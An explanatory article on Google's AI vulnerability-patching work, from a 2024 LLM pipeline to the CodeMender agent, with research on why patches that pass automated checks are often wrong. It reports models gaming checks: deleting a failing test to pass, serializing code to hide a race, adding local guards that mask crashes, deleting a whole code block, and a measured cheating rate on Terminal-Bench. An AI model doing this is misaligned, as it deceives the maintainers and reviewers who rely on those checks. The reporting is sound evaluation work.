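# Google's CodeMender and the case that AI can safely patch software vulnerabilities

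## How did Google first use AI to fix bugs, and how well did it work?

CodeMender is an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in steps. Its task is to find the cause of a security flaw in source code, write a fix and test it. By the time Google DeepMind (2025) announced it that October, the team had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. This section starts with an earlier and much simpler Google experiment, from January 2024, because its report covers what human reviewers did with the patches as well as what the models produced.

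A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. A patch is a change to the source code that aims to remove the flaw. These three lines of the programming language C contain a common kind of flaw:

```c
char name[8];
for (int i = 0; i <= 8; i++)
    name[i] = input[i];
```

The first line reserves room for eight characters, numbered 0 to 7. The loop copies nine, because `<=` lets `i` reach 8, and it writes the ninth to the memory next to `name`. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls `input` can sometimes use it to corrupt the program's data or take over the program. The patch changes `i <= 8` to `i < 8`.

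C does not prevent the bad write, and the program may run for years without visible trouble. A sanitizer adds checks to the program that report an error when the program touches memory outside the permitted block. The report includes a stack trace, which lists the functions in progress at the moment of failure, usually with the file and line number for each. The checks only help if the program reaches the faulty line. Fuzzing makes that more likely by running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail.

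Machines can do all of that overnight. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. Language models now find flaws too. The Next Web reported that the US vulnerability database logged 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, close to the total for all of 2025. Attacks have not risen to match. Fixing flaws is slower because somebody has to understand the mistake, change the code without breaking anything else, and get the change approved by the project's maintainers. By 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. That gap is very large, even allowing for the fact that patches always lag behind reports and some reports may prove mistaken.

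### A five-step pipeline

Google had a backlog of known bugs in its own code. Its sanitizer tests ran after engineers had merged their changes, so the bugs these tests found didn't block anyone's work and tended to wait longer for a fix. Google said the whole industry had long struggled to find enough engineering hours to fix known bugs. Jan Keller, a technical program manager at Google, gave another reason in Dark Reading's *AI-Generated Patches Could Ease Developer, Operations Workload*, saying that engineers find a new feature more interesting than an old sanitizer bug.

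Keller and the software engineer Jan Nowakowski tried using large language models (LLMs) to fix part of the backlog. *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) describes a five-step pipeline: find the bugs, reproduce and isolate them, generate fixes, test the fixes, and select the best one for human review.

The service looked for bugs in all of Google's C, C++, Java and Go projects during off-peak hours. When a test failed, it saved everything from the run, especially the stack trace, in case a model needed it later. It also had to be able to repeat the test on demand, because some bugs show up only on some runs and an engineer might fix a bug by hand before the pipeline got to it.

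To isolate the bug, the team had to decide which code to show the LLM, which could take in only a limited amount of text. Most files fitted whole, so the team selected code by file. Picking the right file was hard because the file in which a program fails may not contain the mistake. (If the limit of 8 in the loop above came from another file, the sanitizer would still point at the copying line.) The team first used a rule of thumb, taking the first file on the stack trace that shared a directory with the test. They also asked the LLM to choose, which worked less well than they had hoped. Finally, they trained a small separate model on thousands of similar past bugs. It scored each file on how likely it was to contain the code that needed changing, and the scores determined which files the LLM would try to fix, and in what order.

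The prompt was short. The example in *AI-powered patching* tells the model that it is a senior software engineer who fixes sanitizer errors, and a comment in the code marks the failing line and names the type of error. This worked better than supplying the stack trace and the code and asking for a fix, though Nowakowski and Keller give no figures for the comparison. They attribute the difference to the function names in a stack trace, which can be abstract and which the models of the time had trouble connecting to the code. The comment made that connection for the model, but the model still had to find the cause of the error. In the three-line example, the comment would mark line 3, where the bad write happens, and the model would have to work out that the mistake is on line 2. Nowakowski and Keller also found that tailoring prompts to individual bugs was not worth the effort.

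Different models were better at different types of error, so the pipeline tried several in sequence. It gave each model a few attempts and moved on to the next only if all of those attempts failed. Nowakowski and Keller do not say which model went first.

The LLM's answers had to be converted into patches before they could be tested, because models often surrounded the code with extra text or returned only part of a file. The pipeline showed the model examples of the right format, asked it to enclose the code in special symbols, and had it repeat a few unchanged lines on either side so that simple text matching could find where the new code belonged. The pipeline could then build the resulting commit (a packaged change to the codebase) and run it against the tests and the sanitizer. Keller told Dark Reading that these checks eliminated a large portion of the candidates, either because the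 software no longer ran or because the bug was still there. Eitan Worcel of the code-fixing startup Mobb pointed out in the same article that without such checks, the work would merely shift from finding flaws to testing patches.

Nowakowski and Keller required two rounds of human review before a patch that passed the tests could enter Google's code. Their team reviewed the patches first and discarded those it judged to be bad. The code owners, the engineers responsible for that part of the codebase, then made the final decision on the rest.

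### What the pipeline achieved

The team began with a general LLM and a smaller model specialised in code, which fixed around 5% of the bugs. The best result, 15%, came from a version of Gemini, Google's main family of LLMs, that the company had trained further on coding tasks, including several thousand earlier sanitizer fixes. The published numbers don't show how much of the improvement came from a stronger underlying model and how much from training on earlier fixes.

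By the end of January 2024, Google had accepted several hundred of these commits, and several hundred more were being validated. The first human reviewers rejected roughly 10–20% of the commits that reached them. Code owners accepted about 95% of the rest without discussion.

The worked example in the middle column applies these rates to a round number of bugs. Nowakowski and Keller do not state whether they counted the 15% before or after human review, so the example assumes they counted it before. The right-hand column shows what changes if they counted it after the first review.

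| Stage | 15% counted before review | 15% counted after first review |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fixes that pass the automated tests | 150 | 167–188 |
| Fixes left after the first human review | 120–135 | 150 |
| Fixes that code owners accept without discussion | 114–128 | about 142 |

On either reading, a person still has to write the fix for more than 800 of the 1,000 bugs, so the choice does not matter much. The saving is still real. Nowakowski and Keller estimate that an engineer takes two hours on average to create such a commit, so 114–128 of them represent about 230 to 260 hours of work, and Google finds many thousands of new bugs a year. The net saving would be smaller, because people also spent time on two rounds of review, but Nowakowski and Keller do not report how much.

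Four types of error accounted for most of the fixes. From the highest success rate to the lowest, they were:

1. uninitialized values, where a program reads a variable before storing anything in it;
2. data races, where two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and the result depends on which gets there first;
3. buffer overflows, as in the example above;
4. temporal memory errors, where a program uses memory after giving it up.

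The ranking does not include a rate for each type. Uninitialized values came first, which is unsurprising because the fix is often a single line that sets a starting value. The models also handled less trivial cases, such as initializing matrices and images with the appropriate library methods. Buffer overflows, which are prominent among the flaws Anthropic has published in 2026, came third.

The 15% is a success rate for sanitizer bugs found in Google's unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program), and it does not translate directly into a rate for closing security holes. Nowakowski and Keller use "bugs" and "vulnerabilities" interchangeably, but many sanitizer bugs are of no use to an attacker, and they do not report how many of the fixed bugs could have been exploited. Meta (2025) credited their report with pioneering the use of LLMs on crashes found by fuzzing, which is a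 slightly different source of bugs from unit tests.

### The bad fixes

The 10–20% of commits that the first reviewers rejected are arguably the most informative part of the experiment, because they had already passed the automated checks. Some did not fix the problem, and others fixed it in a way that made the code worse. Nowakowski and Keller describe three bad suggestions but don't say at which stage they caught each one.

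In one case, the model "fixed" the code by removing the failing test. A pipeline that checks only for failing tests would count this as a success, even though the bug would still be there.

Another fix removed a data race by making the code run sequentially, and added a comment explaining that it could not run in parallel because of the race. This gives up the benefit of parallel code, which is usually speed, and an ordinary test of whether the program gives the right answer would not detect the loss.

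The model also produced provisional fixes that left a "TODO", a programmer's note to come back later and do the job properly. It had fairly clearly learned this from the commits it trained on, because engineers leave such notes when something more urgent comes up. Nowakowski and Keller's answer was to clean up the training examples. That should help with TODOs, but it may not stop a model from deleting tests, since deleting a test is a quick way to satisfy the check whatever the training examples look like. Later work at Google suggests that passing such checks is still weak evidence that a patch is good. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) inspected AI patches for 50 sanitizer bugs and found that a patch passing the bug's own test had only about an even chance of being acceptable.

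### Why did code owners accept 95%?

The 95% looks like the most impressive number in the report. It was higher than the rate for changes by human programmers, which often provoke questions and comments. Nowakowski and Keller offered two possible explanations. Their filtering may have removed the bad patches before any code owner saw them. Or code owners may have trusted the patches more because a machine had made them, in which case part of the 95% reflects weaker scrutiny. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

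The type of change probably mattered too. Human changes include new features and redesigns, which give a reviewer far more to argue about than a line that sets a variable to zero. A fair comparison would use human fixes for the same kinds of sanitizer bug.

The best evidence that reviewers may over-trust AI code comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people as they reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from AI coding agents on GitHub over seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of these pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, when they also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. However, the AI code may have improved, and the study had no direct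 measure of its quality. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

However, 64.9% of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. In addition, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change that they could not fully verify in time, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers may act differently when they are busy.

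Experiments measure behaviour more directly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an LLM. The label made people look for longer (up to 60% longer where the code was more complex), but their eyes jumped about the same distance each time, which suggests that they read the code no more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues did not score how many of the faults planted in the code people caught, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted, but complexity did. They accepted incorrect revisions more often as the code got more complex.

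So an AI label alone does not seem to make reviewers too trusting, though a long run of acceptable patches might. Whether that applies to Google in 2024 depends on how many patches each code owner saw, which Nowakowski and Keller do not report. Several hundred commits across a codebase of that size could easily mean one or two per person, too few to form a habit. Google could have tested for this by slipping a few known bad patches into the queue and counting how many the code owners caught, but Nowakowski and Keller report no such test. They recommended telling developers what errors LLMs can make and instructing them to evaluate the suggestions rigorously.

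### From pipeline to agent

In the 2024 design, a fixed pipeline selected the file, marked the line and ran the tests, while the LLM filled in the code. Fixes that spanned several files were left for future work. A year later, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, gave an LLM control of the process. Their agent, Passerine, could search Google's code, open and edit files, and run tests in any order it chose, for up to 25 steps. CodeMender is also an agent.

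Passerine produced at least one plausible patch, meaning one that passed the bug's tests, for 78% of 50 sanitizer bugs. It produced at least one patch that the researchers judged equivalent to the human fix for 62%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 15% from a year earlier, because the two numbers measure different things. Rondon and colleagues had selected bugs that an agent could reasonably attempt, leaving out any whose human fix ran to 150 lines or more, and they ran Passerine 20 separate times on each bug.

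## How does CodeMender work, and what has Google shown it can do?

CodeMender has more tools than Passerine had, including a debugger and several kinds of program analysis that help it find why a program fails. The main public account of its design is the blog post that announced it, *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), which describes the system's parts in more detail than its results.

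### From crash to patch

In October 2025, CodeMender ran on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. To find the cause of a flaw, the agent uses a debugger, which can pause a running program and show the values it holds, and a browser for looking up other parts of the source code. It also has five kinds of analysis available:

- Static analysis examines code without running it, for instance to trace where a value could have come from.
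- Dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs. Sanitizers are one example.
- Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results.
- Fuzzing can look for new failures in the patched program as well as the original one.
- SMT solvers work out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions.

For the loop that copies nine characters into a buffer with room for eight, a solver can check whether any `i` satisfies both `0 <= i <= 8` (the loop runs) and `i >= 8` (the write lands outside the buffer). The value 8 satisfies both. The patch changes the first condition to `0 <= i < 8`, and then no value satisfies both. This rules out the bad write for every possible `i`, whereas a test covers only the inputs it runs. Real code is much harder to turn into conditions like these, and Popa and Flynn do not say how often CodeMender managed it.

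After writing a patch, the agent tests it. A separate critique agent, also built on an LLM, compares the old code with the new and looks for changes that might break something. If a check fails, the main agent revises the patch and tries again.

In 2025, Google's researchers reviewed every patch that passed automatic validation before submitting it to an open-source project. Popa and Flynn write that the validation ensures that changes are correct, but the human review suggests that Google was not relying on it.

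Unlike the model in the 2024 pipeline, CodeMender can search for a vulnerability's cause on its own, including in other files, and use the results of failed checks to improve its patch.

### Two repairs

Popa and Flynn describe two repairs that show why this freedom matters. In the first, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, which is an overflow in memory the program reserved while running. The cause was elsewhere, in code that read XML, a text format built from nested elements. A program reading XML usually keeps a stack of open elements, adding one at each opening tag and removing one at each closing tag. This program managed its stack incorrectly.

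CodeMender used the debugger's output and a code search to trace the crash back to a problem with the stack, and its final patch changed only a few lines. A length check at the point of the crash might well have stopped the sanitizer from reporting an error, but it would not have fixed the stack.

The second flaw concerned an object's lifetime, the period between a program creating an object and freeing its memory. Temporal memory errors, the last of the four types in the 2024 ranking, involve object lifetimes. The project used a custom system to generate C code, and CodeMender changed that system as part of the fix. Running the generator again would normally erase a patch made only to the generated C.

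Both fixes are harder than setting a starting value for a variable. But Google picked the examples, and Popa and Flynn do not name either project, so an outsider cannot easily check whether the fixes were complete. The examples show that CodeMender can do this kind of work at least some of the time.

### Preventing overflows in libwebp

CodeMender can also change code before anyone has found a flaw in it. Google tried this on parts of libwebp, its widely used library for compressing images. The agent added annotations for `-fbounds-safety`, a compiler option that adds checks to C code to keep memory accesses within bounds.

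C needs the help because a pointer, which holds the address of some data, does not record how much data is there. An annotation supplies the missing length:

```c
void clear(char *__counted_by(size) name, int size) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= size; i++)
        name[i] = 0;
}
```

`__counted_by(size)` means that `name` points to `size` characters. The loop has the same `<=` mistake as before. With the option on, the compiler inserts a check before the write, and this check stops the program when `i` reaches `size`.

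Adding annotations to an existing library is tedious, because each one can cause compiler errors elsewhere. In one of Google's examples, CodeMender had to resolve an error about a pointer named `bit_depths`. In another, it changed a function, and an LLM judge (a language model that assesses a patch) found that the new version behaved differently. CodeMender then corrected the function. Popa and Flynn do not report how often the judge is wrong.

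Libwebp was a sensible target because attackers had used a heap buffer overflow in it, CVE-2023-4863, as part of a 2023 zero-click attack on iPhones, which needed no action from the owner. Popa and Flynn claim that the annotations would have made this flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated code, "unexploitable forever".

The claim is roughly right for the attack it refers to, in which someone overwrites memory to run their own code, because the check stops the program before the bad write happens. But the flaw remains, and a malicious image can still crash the program. On a phone that may only be a nuisance, while on a server that processes images for many people, repeated crashes could amount to an outage.

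The protection also has gaps. It covers only annotated code, and only when whoever builds the library uses a compiler that supports the option and turns it on. It does not address temporal memory errors. Annotations can also be wrong, and if one gives too short a length, the program may stop on a valid image.

Even so, this is arguably a better use of AI than repairing flaws one at a time, because the compiler enforces the limit even if the model didn't understand the rest of the code. Google plans to go further. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team expects run-time checks to bring diminishing returns within a few years, and favours moving to languages such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors when the code is compiled. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that agents running Argon, a Google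 model from autumn 2026, had replaced 32,000 lines of a video decoder with Rust and were rewriting more than 800,000 lines of an operating system kernel. The kernel work was still going through audits, testing and review.

### The 72 fixes

Open-source projects accepted the 72 fixes over six months, or about three a week. These fixes are the best public evidence for the 2025 system, because maintainers had to decide that each change was worth having. Some of the projects had as many as 4.5 million lines of code, but a project's size is a poor guide to the difficulty of a fix, since a patch to a huge project may change only a few lines.

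Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches Google submitted, how many the maintainers rejected, or how many Google's own reviewers threw out first, and these are the figures that matter most. Seventy-two acceptances would be excellent out of 80 submissions, but out of 400 they would mean that maintainers had rejected or not yet answered more than four in five. Because the researchers filtered the patches, the 72 acceptances measure the combined work of CodeMender and its reviewers.

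Popa and Flynn also do not say which projects accepted the fixes, so it is unclear how many of those projects, like libwebp, belong to Google. They do not give the severity of the flaws or say whether any project later reverted a fix. Information about reverts would be especially useful because some regressions appear only after months of ordinary use.

Outsiders could in principle answer several of these questions from public repositories, but commits that name CodeMender are hard to find by searching, and Google does not appear to have published a list. Popa and Flynn promised technical papers and reports "in the coming months", but fourteen months later no paper on CodeMender itself seems to have appeared.

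Other researchers have published this kind of figure. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz*, a study of a different agent, reports plausible patches for 61–72% of a set of past vulnerabilities and similar performance on unpatched ones. A plausible patch may still be wrong, but the figure at least shows how often the agent failed to produce one.

### The 2026 product

Google Cloud opened CodeMender to customers in preview on 21 July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, describe a service that looks for flaws as well as fixing them. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists a command for each stage:

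- `cm find` scans the code for flaws. Customers can also import a list from another scanner.
- `cm verify` builds the program and attacks it, to see whether a suspected flaw is exploitable.
- `cm fix` writes a patch and tests it.

The agent runs on Google's servers, while the builds, tests and attacks run on machines that the customer controls. The customer can confine these processes to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Sandboxing seems wise for software that runs attack code, but it is optional in the local client.

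Verifying that a flaw is real should save developers from reviewing unnecessary fixes. It can also produce an input that triggers the flaw, which can be tried again after the patch. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more skilled attacker might succeed where the agent failed.

CodeMender proposes patches but does not apply them to the customer's repository. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, a developer must review and approve every change first. Before that review, an LLM judge checks for "program equivalence", which Google defines as fixing the root cause without altering the program's intended behaviour. A security patch has to change what the program does with a malicious input, so a person or a model has to decide which behaviour was intended.

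The product also changes who reviews patches. In 2025, Google's researchers saw each patch before the maintainers did. With the product, a customer's developer may be the first person to see a patch, with no specialist to remove the bad ones beforehand. Google's engineers do review the patches that CodeMender supplies through OSS-Fuzz, but Kilian and Ingram call this temporary. Google published the share of patches that its first reviewers rejected in 2024, but not the equivalent figure for CodeMender, which would be among the most useful for a customer to know.

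The 2025 results may not apply to the Google Cloud version, because the default model in its documentation is Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer but lighter model than Deep Think.

Gerstenhaber and Viernickel include praise from Salesforce, Robinhood and Palo Alto Networks. Robinhood's head of security operations, for example, says CodeMender found critical vulnerabilities that the company's other AI tools had missed. Google selected these endorsements for a product launch, and none includes the number of patches the company tried or kept, so they are best treated as marketing.

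Google's general advice on AI fixes is more cautious than its promotion of CodeMender. IT Brief Australia reported that a Google paper recommends regression tests, proof that the fix works and human approval, followed by automated rollback if something still goes wrong. The paper also recommends permanent logs of which model proposed each change, which tests ran and who approved it. Many of the open questions about the 72 fixes could be answered with logs like these.

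### Use on Google's own code

Google now uses AI patching heavily on its own software, and LLMs draft candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. *Stronger with every update*, from the Chrome team, describes one agent that proposes several fixes for a bug and a critic agent that picks the best. The two go back and forth as if in a code review, and other agents write tests before a developer looks at the result.

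Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. An increase this large would be hard to explain without AI, but AI also found many more bugs to fix over the same period. The Chrome team does not say how many of the 1,072 fixes came from a model, how much developers had to change them, or how many caused regressions.

CodeMender's contribution is even harder to isolate in Chrome, where developers run it alongside Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent, in a system that checks all new changes every 24 hours. The Chrome team credits this system with blocking more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026, which is evidence of its ability to find flaws.

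Google Cloud has a similar pipeline. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Betz and Shah (2026) describe separate agents that reproduce a crash, trace the failure, write a patch and run regression tests before a human reviews the patch. They do not say whether CodeMender is part of this pipeline. They write that learning from past runs has raised the success rate for fixes, but do not give the rate.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

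Alongside the preview, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model trained to find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities. Google limited it to governments and trusted partners because the same skills would help attackers. Its successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber, followed in September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners in the access programme, while other Cloud customers use CodeMender with public models.

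The published results for 3.5 Flash Cyber are about finding and exploiting flaws. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that the model found 55 confirmed issues in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that CodeMender was using the model to find and fix flaws in Chrome, Android, Cloud, Ads and YouTube, but gives no figures for the fixes.

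Results for patching came with the later models. The main external test is CWE-bench, from the company Collinear, which measures how well models fix security flaws. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* gives the new cyber model 47.2%, just behind a leading rival at 47.8%. The larger Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, did better in October. Google DeepMind lists these scores, with separate tests for finding and exploiting flaws:

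| Task | Test | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | SEC-bench Pro | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | not listed |
| Exploiting flaws | ExploitGym | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| Fixing flaws | CWE-bench | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

The tests use different problems, so scores of 88.2% and 71.0% do not mean that Carbon fixes four-fifths of what it finds. But the fixing results are strong, and the best models have similar scores. It is unclear how much of the rise from 47% to 71% comes from better models and how much from changes to the test or its settings. Google DeepMind presents these as scores for the models, so they don't measure what CodeMender's tools and checks add.

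Google makes much larger claims about Chrome. It reports that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times more correct patches than the best commercial models. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Chrome team found Carbon more than 10 times better at producing high-quality fixes than another lab's large model. Neither claim includes the underlying success rates. "Ten times better" could mean that 10% of fixes were high-quality against 1%, or 80% against 8%, and a company would need to know which to decide how closely to review the patches.

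The Carbon claim is also hard to reconcile with CWE-bench, where Carbon's score is at most 1.2 times that of any rival Google lists. If the Chrome team was measuring the share of bugs fixed, the other lab's model must have fixed fewer than 10%. Chrome's bugs may be much harder to fix than CWE-bench's, or "high-quality" may be a strict standard. The rival may also have refused often. Popa and Flynn noted in July that Claude models newer than Opus 4.6 would not do one of their bug-finding tests because of built-in safeguards. Refusals would count against a model in such a comparison but are little evidence of how well it writes patches.

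Another Carbon result is relevant to the kind of bad fix Google saw in 2024, when a model deleted the failing test. Pogorelec reported that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Carbon attempted to cheat 0.4% of the time and never succeeded. Google also reported 26% fewer actions outside the task's scope. Both results are encouraging, and a patch that changes only what it needs to is easier to review. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, reported that Google opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses in November, so outside researchers can now run their own patching tests.

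## How much does it prove when a patch passes its checks?

CodeMender relies on automatic checks to discard bad patches before a person sees them, but a patch that passes can still be wrong. Three research teams manually reviewed patches that had passed automatic checks and judged between 38% and 62% of them wrong or unacceptable. The range is wide partly because the teams used different checks and judged the patches by different standards.

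The usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The code compiles | Almost everything, since a patch that does nothing also compiles |
| The triggering input no longer causes a crash | Other inputs that reach the same mistake |
| The project's existing tests pass | Damage to behaviour that no test covers |
| Related crashing inputs no longer cause a crash | Crashing inputs that nobody found, and features that the patch broke |
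| Behaviour on harmless inputs is unchanged | Harmless inputs that nobody tried, and mistakes the original program already made |
| An LLM judge approves | Anything the model overlooks or misunderstands |
| A person approves | Anything the reviewer overlooks or misunderstands |

The order is only rough, because the checks test for different things. For instance, a person can approve a patch that still crashes if nobody ran it.

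### A patch that rejects every valid name

Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, give an example of a patch that passes the usual checks and breaks the program. It comes from OpenSC, an open-source library for smart cards, and the flaw is in a function that creates a file for a given name. In simplified form:

```c
if (parse(name, &type))
    return NULL;
profile->df[type] = file;
```

`parse` converts the name to a number, stores it in `type` and returns 0 if it succeeds. C treats 0 as false, so the function returns `NULL` only when parsing fails. Otherwise it uses the number as a position in the array `df`. Nothing checks that the array is long enough, so a name that converts to a large number makes the program write outside it.

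The developers added the missing check. The wrong patch adds one too, but with two mistakes:

```c
if (parse(name, &type) || type >= COUNT)         // developers' patch
if (!parse(name, &type) || type >= COUNT - 1)    // wrong patch
```

`||` means "or", and `COUNT` is the number of positions in the array. The `!` reverses the first condition, so the wrong patch rejects every name that parses successfully. The `- 1` would also exclude the last valid position, but the first condition has already rejected every valid name.

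| Input | Original program | Developers' patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering input | Crash | Rejected | Rejected |
| Valid name | File created | File created | Rejected |
| Result of the usual checks | – | Pass | Pass |

The wrong patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's own tests, which don't cover the behaviour it breaks. Related crashing inputs would not expose the error either, because the patch rejects them too, but a single valid name does.

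### The original program as a reference

The original program has a flaw, but it handles most inputs correctly, so Sarker and Lahiri use it as the reference for how the patched program should behave. Call the original program *V* and the patched program *P*. Let *B* be the set of inputs that *V* handles without a crash or a sanitizer error, and let Obs(*V*, *x*) be what *V* observably does with input *x*. As well as stopping the original crash, the patch must satisfy this condition:

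Obs(*P*, *x*) = Obs(*V*, *x*) for every *x* in *B*

A single input in *B* on which the original and patched programs differ proves that the patch changed the program's behaviour. A developer can confirm the difference by running both versions on that input.

Agreement is weaker evidence because *B* is usually far too large to test in full. A checker tries a finite sample, and the programs may still differ on an input outside it. If the wrong patch above had only its second mistake, it would agree with the original on every name except those for the last valid position, and a thousand tests could easily miss the difference.

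A difference also doesn't prove that the patch is wrong, because *B* includes inputs that the original handles badly without crashing. In another OpenSC flaw, the code freed a file's memory when an earlier call returned 0, and then used that memory. The developers changed the condition so that the code frees the memory and reports an error only when the call returns a negative number, which signals a failure. The original had ignored those failures, so the correct patch changes what happens on inputs that never caused a crash, and fails the test.

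Sarker and Lahiri evaluated the method on 385 patches, all of which stopped the original crash. Of these, 134 were the developers' own patches or equivalent to them, and the other 251 were wrong. Running the patched programs on harmless inputs and watching for new failures caught only 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing the patched programs' behaviour with that of the original programs on the same inputs caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches.

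Inputs made by altering the triggering input caught only 10% of the wrong patches. The researchers caught 64% by having Claude Opus 4.6 read both versions of the code, predict where they would behave differently, and write inputs to show it. The model's predictions alone, without running either program, caught 79% of the wrong patches but also flagged 19% of the correct ones. A prediction is weaker evidence than a run, though, because only about 65% of the predictions produced a difference when the researchers turned them into harmless inputs and ran them.

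Suppose that half of 100 plausible patches are wrong, which is close to what Cambronero and colleagues found for sanitizer bugs at Google. At the rates for running both programs, the comparison would flag 32 of the 50 wrong patches and 9 of the 50 good ones. This would usefully reduce the share of wrong patches from 50% to about 31%, but 18 of the 59 patches it cleared would still be wrong.

The rates may also differ for patches that AI agents write. Sarker and Lahiri made their wrong patches by adding small errors to developers' patches, such as reversed conditions and off-by-one limits. AI agents often put a sensible-looking fix in the wrong place instead.

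### Stopping the crash without fixing the cause

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. Mruby compiles a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array, and the code that runs the instructions relies on this. In one situation the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments unpacked. The running program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read from the wrong place in memory.

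The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred to make sure the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar operations elsewhere could still cause one. If the first argument was itself an array, the check passed, and the program used that array as the whole list of arguments and gave a wrong answer without any error.

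For these silent failures, comparing each patch with the original program favors the wrong patch. The agent's patch matches the original because it keeps the wrong answer, while the developers' patch looks suspicious because it corrects that answer.

To avoid this problem, Shen and colleagues compared each patch with a correct fix that they had prepared by hand. Their benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. For each task they used fuzzing to find related crashing inputs, mostly by varying the triggering input, and harmless inputs on which to compare the programs' output. They also ran the project's tests. The table gives the share of tasks on which four of the 11 agents passed, with each column adding to the checks before it:

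| Agent and model | Triggering input | Related crashing inputs | Behaviour and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |

The first three rows are the best results in the benchmark. Testing with only the triggering input would have made these agents look nearly perfect, and would have overstated the success rate across all 11 agents by a factor of 1.83. Raising the budget limit from $5 to $25 per task improved the best agent's success rate only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%.

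Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. Of these, 41 only added a local guard, as in the mruby case. Other failures were cruder. Buttercup, an agent from the security company Trail of Bits, stopped an overflow in a network-analysis library by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

Shen and colleagues deliberately made PatchBench hard by choosing only flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. Such flaws made up 92 of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, an older benchmark, so the scores above probably apply to a minority of bugs. CodeMender was not tested. The last row uses the default model in CodeMender's documentation, but with a general-purpose coding agent in place of CodeMender's own tools and checks. Newer models may also do better.

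Still, wrong patches are common on more typical bugs too. In *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz*, researchers inspected 88 plausible patches for a random sample of past OSS-Fuzz bugs and judged only 40 correct. "Plausible" was a low standard, because a patch only had to compile and stop the original crash. Some of the wrong patches handled the triggering input but missed related cases, and others made unnecessary changes to the program's logic. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The agent also produced plausible patches for 33 of 45 bugs that maintainers had not yet fixed. The researchers submitted several, and maintainers had merged five by the time the study appeared. The merges are good evidence that some patches were useful, but they don't give an error rate for the rest.

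A study by 1Password's research group, Off-by-1 Labs, found an even lower success rate. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, the group generated 6,080 patches for six recent vulnerabilities, and 26% fixed the flaw without changing the program's behaviour. Another 20% fixed it but changed the behaviour, and the rest failed or introduced a new vulnerability. Because the study covered only six vulnerabilities, one or two difficult ones could greatly affect these figures.

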